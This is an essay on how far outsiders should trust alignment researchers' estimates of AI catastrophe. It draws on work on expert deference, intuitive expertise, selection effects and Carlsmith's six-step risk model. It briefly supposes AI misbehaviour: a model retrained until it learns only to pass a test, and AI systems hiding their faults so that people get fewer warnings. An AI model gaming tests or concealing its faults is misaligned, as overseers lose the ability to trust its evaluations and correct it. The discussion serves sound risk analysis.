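Suppose a researcher has an 80% chance of concluding that alignment is hard if it is, and a 40% chance if it isn't. A layperson who starts out 50% confident that alignment is hard should move to 67% after hearing one researcher reach that conclusion. If four more reach it independently, the layperson should move to 97%. If the other four are only repeating the first, the layperson should stay at 67%.

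Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from one fellowship programme, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be. It is still some evidence. Goldman points out that a second expert's agreement adds evidence when that expert has listened to the first one's reasons, thought of new objections and found that those objections fail. Alignment researchers criticise one another's work often enough that some of their agreement is of this kind.

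Interests can distort a whole body of research. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In alignment, a research group that depends on donations has a reason to make the problem sound serious, while a company that sells AI has a reason to make it sound manageable. Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect, because the other experts they would consult share it too.

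Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. A layperson who sees a forecaster pass many such tests has good reason to trust the next forecast without understanding the method.

Nobody can usefully check a forecast of human extinction in this way, so the next best option is to check the same people's short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for experts in its 2022 tournament and found no meaningful relationship between their accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Experts who were worried about AI and experts who were sceptical had made very similar near-term predictions, so the results couldn't favour either side.

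Goldman's conclusion is mixed, and some later philosophers are more pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that assessing rival experts' reliability won't dependably lead a layperson to a better justified judgment. That seems about right for alignment difficulty. The tests give a layperson reasons to prefer alignment researchers to people who have never studied the subject, but hardly any basis for choosing between a researcher who gives 95% and one who gives 35%.

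### What alignment researchers have had a chance to learn

Experts often can't fully explain their judgments, so another approach is to ask whether they have been in a position to develop good judgment. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein addressed this question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Klein had spent much of his studying people whose intuition works, but they mostly agreed.

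They concluded that trustworthy intuition requires an environment with regular patterns and a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, even though they couldn't at first describe what they had noticed.

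Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. Tetlock found that experts' long-term forecasts of political events were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment more than the experts. Their example is that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female, but nobody can say how.

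Most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at judging "hard" data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Professionals often can't tell which parts of their work they lack the skill for, and neither can the people who rely on them.

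Alignment research looks fractionated in this way. A researcher who changes how a model is trained can find out within days or weeks whether it lies less often in tests, and after many such experiments may become good at predicting the results. But nobody has seen how an AI system far more capable than people behaves, so nobody has had practice at predicting it. Carlsmith's alignment step is closer to predicting how such a system would behave than to predicting test results.

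Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true. An alignment researcher could be misled in a similar way by retraining a model until it stops failing a test. Each success would increase the researcher's confidence, even if the model had learned only how to pass the test.

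This criticism has limits, because Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. A well-tested theory can support predictions about things nobody has seen, such as the eclipse of 2130. But alignment researchers have no theory with that kind of record, so a forecast of alignment difficulty still depends heavily on judgment about which arguments and experiments matter most.

Superforecasters and everyone else who makes such forecasts also lack feedback. The third step of the single-domain claim requires only that alignment researchers be better than other people, and knowing how current systems fail probably gives them some advantage. But the advantage may be small, and their confidence doesn't reliably show how large it is. Kahneman and Klein point out that people become confident when their information fits together well, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. A researcher who is 95% sure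 that alignment will be hard may be that confident only because they have heard the same argument in many forms.

### Who becomes an alignment researcher

People who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe are more likely to spend their careers trying to prevent one. This can make a field too pessimistic even if every member is honest and careful.

Suppose 1,000 people look into the risk from AI and reach different estimates. Those who are more worried are more likely to join the field.

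| Estimate of the risk | People | Share who join the field | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| 10% | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| 26% | 200 | 20% | 40 |

The average estimate among all 1,000 people is 10%, but among the 64 who join the field it is 19.5%. If the right answer is 10% and people differ only because of random errors, the field's average is nearly twice what it should be.

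Defenders of alignment researchers can fairly reply that the correction depends on why people's estimates differ, a point one commenter on Carlsmith's report made. Perhaps the 200 most worried people have understood something the others have missed, and the right answer is 26%. In that case, the field's 19.5% is much closer to the truth than the whole group's 10%. The table is the same either way, so knowing that selection occurred doesn't tell us which way to correct.

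Field's survey gives this reply some support. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew the idea fairly well or better, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. As with Field's other correlations, causation could run in either direction. Field adds that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer the survey.

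The 2023 adversarial collaboration separates these explanations a little better, because its sceptics studied the subject at length without having chosen it as a career, and their estimates barely moved. However, the organisers had picked them for their low estimates, and people who have already heard some of the arguments and remained unconvinced may be unusually hard to persuade. A cleaner test would be to pay a random group of capable people to study alignment for several months and compare their estimates before and after.

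People also face pressure to give low estimates. Another commenter on Carlsmith's report suspected that some people privately think the risk is 25% or 70%, worry about looking like crackpots, and find a way to justify a figure between 1% and 10%. Correcting only for the pressures on pessimists would therefore introduce another bias.

### Adopting one figure without the other

Suppose a minister decides to trust a particular alignment researcher despite these doubts. Philosophers have a precise account of what that involves. To defer to an expert about a claim is to adopt the expert's probability for it. Gallow expresses the rule as a conditional probability:

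P(A | the expert's probability for A is n) = n

If the minister learns that the researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that alignment is hard, the minister should think so too. Philosophers call a set of probabilities that someone adopts in this way an expert function, and it need not belong to a person. *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall 2004) discusses the best-known example, the Principal Principle, under which people should match their confidence to the objective chances. Someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident that it will.

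Unlike objective chances, human experts can guide us on only some subjects. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) distinguish global deference, which covers every question, from local deference, which covers only some. They note that we defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

They also say that you defer to someone when you would rather have them decide for you, using their probabilities, than decide for yourself using your own. If you defer only about tomorrow's weather, you would hand over only the decisions whose results depend on it. A minister might let an alignment researcher place a bet on how hard alignment will be. But the results of a law on AI also depend on how companies and other countries respond, so trusting the researcher about alignment is no reason to let them write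 the law.

Soares's published estimates for the six steps include 90% for alignment difficulty and multiply to 69%. If the minister adopts that 90% but takes the other five figures from the superforecasters, the product is about 0.3%. The minister would then have deferred fully to Soares on alignment and still reached a risk estimate less than 1/200 of his.

Carlsmith's reviewers differed in the same way. Kokotajlo and the anonymous reviewer in the table gave similar figures for alignment difficulty, 75% and 80%, but multiplying each reviewer's six figures gives a probability of catastrophe of 44% for Kokotajlo and 2.3% for the anonymous reviewer. A minister would therefore get a similar estimate of alignment difficulty from either reviewer, but the estimate of catastrophe would depend heavily on which one the minister trusted.

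Someone who defers to the researcher on alignment may still have to reconsider the later steps. If the researcher expects alignment to be hard because AI systems will hide their faults, the minister should also expect fewer early warnings and less chance for people to respond. How much this matters depends partly on things the researcher may know little about, such as how quickly governments act without a warning.

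It is also possible to defer to someone without copying their number exactly. *Local Trust*, a blog post based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, describes a forecaster named Alice who is a little overconfident. When she gives a 75% chance of rain, the right figure for you is 70%. But if you had to choose before hearing her forecast, you would still do better to let her make your bets than to rely on your own guess. Similarly, a minister could think that alignment researchers know much more than the ministry and still lower their figures slightly to allow for selection.

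Gallow's *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* shows that a person can't in general defer fully to each of two experts and also plan to average their figures when they disagree. Suppose a minister consults two researchers, each of whom will say either 20% or 80%. The minister plans to adopt 80% if both say 80%, and 50% if they split. On hearing only that the first researcher says 80%, the minister has to allow for the chance that the second will say 20%. If that chance is even, the minister's figure should be 65%, but full deference to the first researcher would require 80%. So "defer to the specialists" is not a complete instruction when the specialists disagree.

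### If everyone agrees about the rest

Even if all of this is true, the other factors may not be in dispute, and that is the best defence of the single-domain claim. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of a catastrophe is 25% if alignment is hard and zero if it is easy. An alignment researcher can use the 25% without knowing anything about weapons or politics. If the researcher has good reason to think there is a 60% chance that alignment is hard, the total risk is 15%. A political scientist who guesses 30% will get 7.5%. Both use the same 25%, so the researcher's better estimate of alignment difficulty should produce a better total.

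The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, and it explains why the single-domain claim is attractive. But it gives the researcher a smaller advantage than it seems to, because once the 60% is published, anyone who believes it can multiply it by 25% and get the same answer. The researcher is an authority on only one factor and relies on other people's estimates for the rest.

The defence first requires people to agree about the other factors on the assumption that alignment is hard, not just in general. Suppose Priya and Sam both put the chance that alignment is hard at 50% and the chance that people will fail to contain a dangerous AI at 40%. Priya thinks containment would fail 70% of the time if alignment is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. Sam thinks it would fail 40% of the time either way. If a catastrophe requires both hard alignment and failed containment, Priya puts the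 risk at 35% and Sam puts it at 20%. Proof that alignment is hard would raise these figures to 70% and 40%. Yet Priya and Sam would give identical answers to a survey that asked only for the overall chance of hard alignment and of failed containment.

The agreement must also be well founded. Carlsmith's final step, on whether losing power would be an existential catastrophe, seemed the least disputed of the six. Eight of the ten people in the table of reviewers gave it 75% or more, and it accounted for almost none of the variation among the ten. An alignment researcher could reasonably have treated a figure of about 90% as agreed. Then the superforecasters gave it 40%, which would cut the researcher's total by more than half. Carlsmith had admitted he hadn't thought much about that step, and his reviewers' similar answers may have reflected a shared outlook more than independent study.

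Finally, everyone must be estimating the same outcome. Carlsmith's estimate covers power-seeking AI before 2070, so it leaves out misuse and everything later. One reader asked him for a figure covering all AI catastrophes as well, because a narrow definition can make a risk look smaller by moving part of it into another category. If a specialist combines an alignment figure with no deadline and an agreed figure for disempowerment by 2070, the product isn't an estimate of either outcome.

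Current estimates of AI risk don't meet these conditions. The six-step estimates of how likely catastrophe would be if alignment were hard differ by a factor of more than 200. The defence could still work within a smaller group, such as any people who share Carlsmith's views on incentives, disempowerment and the rest, and are unsure only about alignment. An alignment researcher they trusted could settle the question for them, but not for the people who disagree with them most.

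### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

Carlsmith had to decide how far to defer when the superforecasters put the overall risk at 1%, against his original 5%. He moved only slightly towards their estimate. He doubted their written arguments and their long-range numbers taken on their own, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

That reason is stronger than it may sound, because expected news should change a person's mind less than surprising news. Suppose he had put the risk at 10% and thought there was a 75% chance that the superforecasters would come out lower than he did. If a higher answer from them would have raised his estimate to 16%, a lower one should reduce it only to 8%, because his estimate beforehand has to equal the average of what he expects to believe afterwards:

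0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 8% = 10%

These figures are invented. Carlsmith hadn't formally forecast the superforecasters' answers, but in hindsight he thought he would have considered a lower number more likely. He also accepted that if a high number from them would have made him more worried, a low one had to make him at least somewhat less worried.

Carlsmith also saw a problem with judging the superforecasters by their written arguments. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each consideration, and good forecasters may have their greatest advantage there. Someone can weigh considerations very well and still write an unremarkable explanation. Finding nothing new in the superforecasters' arguments may therefore be a poor test of whether their numbers are better.

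Superforecasters in general may not have engaged thoroughly with the case for AI risk. A participant in the 2022 forecasting tournament told Carlsmith that there was barely any debate, at least in their own group. But the superforecasters who reviewed his report did challenge one another's answers, so their figures deserve more weight than quick guesses.

Carlsmith's particular reluctance to defer on the final, philosophical step is reasonable, but it doesn't explain much of the gap between his estimate and the superforecasters'. If he had adopted their median figures for the first five steps and kept his own 95% for the sixth, his total would have fallen from 5% to 0.5%. If he had adopted their figures for only the first four steps (timelines, incentives, alignment and high-impact failures) and kept his own for the last two, it would have fallen only to 4%.

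It is therefore hard to know how far to defer to the superforecasters on disempowerment. They have demonstrated skill at predicting how governments and other institutions behave over months or a few years. That skill is relevant to whether people would regain control after a disaster, but nobody has tested it on an opponent more capable than people. Carlsmith moved partway toward their view, which seems sensible, though the evidence doesn't show how far he should have gone.

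### When most specialists give a higher figure

Carlsmith also faced the opposite complaint, that his estimate was too low compared with those of AI safety specialists. A commenter on his report saw this as part of a wider pattern. In 2017, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours had put the chance of a severe AI catastrophe at between 1% and 10%, but the commenter believed that at least 80% of the specialists put the chance of existential catastrophe alone above 10%. The commenter argued that in an ordinary technical field it would be crazy for a careers guide to contradict most of the specialists, especially without telling readers. If AI is hard to forecast, the commenter added, the guide should have given a wider range instead of one that excluded most specialists' estimates.

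A 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk gives the commenter some support. Respondents estimated the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people using them intended. The median answer was 30%, although answers varied widely.

Carlsmith replied that he had consulted a number of specialists and had formed a different impression of their views. He also didn't think AI safety researchers were comparable to the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science. He would give their estimates more weight if they belonged to a similarly large and established field, with detailed quantitative models and an equally clear understanding of how the harm would happen. A record of correctly predicting catastrophes decades in advance would also persuade him. He also mentioned strong selection effects and pointed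 out that the risk doesn't depend only on the technical side of alignment.

The commenter is right that anyone who rejects most specialists' estimates should admit it and explain why. Another participant, who thought the field might be badly wrong, agreed on this point. A careers guide could reasonably decide that a field's estimates are confused and still recommend the work as important, as long as it tells readers that it has done so.

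But the comparison with an ordinary technical field assumes that the question belongs to a single domain, which is the point in dispute. We trust engineers about bridges because we can see that their bridges stay up. Alignment researchers' estimates of catastrophe have passed no such test, and they also depend on judgments about companies, governments and the value of different futures. If most alignment researchers put the total probability of catastrophe above 10%, a careful outsider has a reason to raise a lower estimate, but not to adopt theirs. Carlsmith's own estimate was above 10% by 2022.

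### Research money, authority on alignment and authority on the whole

People who call alignment the deciding factor may conclude that it should get the most research money, that alignment researchers should have the final word on alignment, or that those researchers should have the final word on catastrophe. Alignment's dominance is a good argument only for giving it the most money.

Even there, a funder has to consider whether research can make progress. Suppose one factor accounts for 50% of the uncertainty, but a research programme has only a 2% chance of resolving it. Another factor accounts for 20%, and a programme that costs the same has a 30% chance of resolving it. On average, the first programme would remove 1% of the original uncertainty and the second would remove 6%. The funder should start with the second programme, even though the first addresses the dominant factor.

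Disagreement among specialists often makes a question worth funding, but it also makes their current answers less trustworthy. If alignment researchers all gave 70% for good and independent reasons, there would be less need to fund more alignment research and more reason to accept the 70%. A field can therefore have a strong case for funding even when its specialists' answers carry little authority.

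A ministry that needs a figure for alignment difficulty now should still ask alignment researchers, since they know the evidence best. It should ask several who trained in different places, and find out how each reached their figure. Kahneman and Klein recommend an exercise called a premortem, in which team members imagine that their plan has failed and spend two minutes writing down why. The ministry could ask each researcher to imagine that their forecast turned out badly wrong and to explain what happened. This wouldn't make an untested forecast reliable, but it might bring out doubts that people who work closely together seldom mention.

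Authority on the whole risk takes more than expertise in its dominant factor. Satta argues that when expert witnesses in court testify outside their own fields, listeners have reason to lower their confidence in the testimony, because the witnesses are less reliable there and because no qualified expert may have been willing to make the same claim. Strong evidence from elsewhere can outweigh this reason for doubt. An alignment researcher who has also studied how governments respond to disasters, or who has a good record on such questions, may be an excellent judge of the whole risk. But so may an economist or a superforecaster who has learned enough about alignment, and they would all have to earn that authority in the same way.
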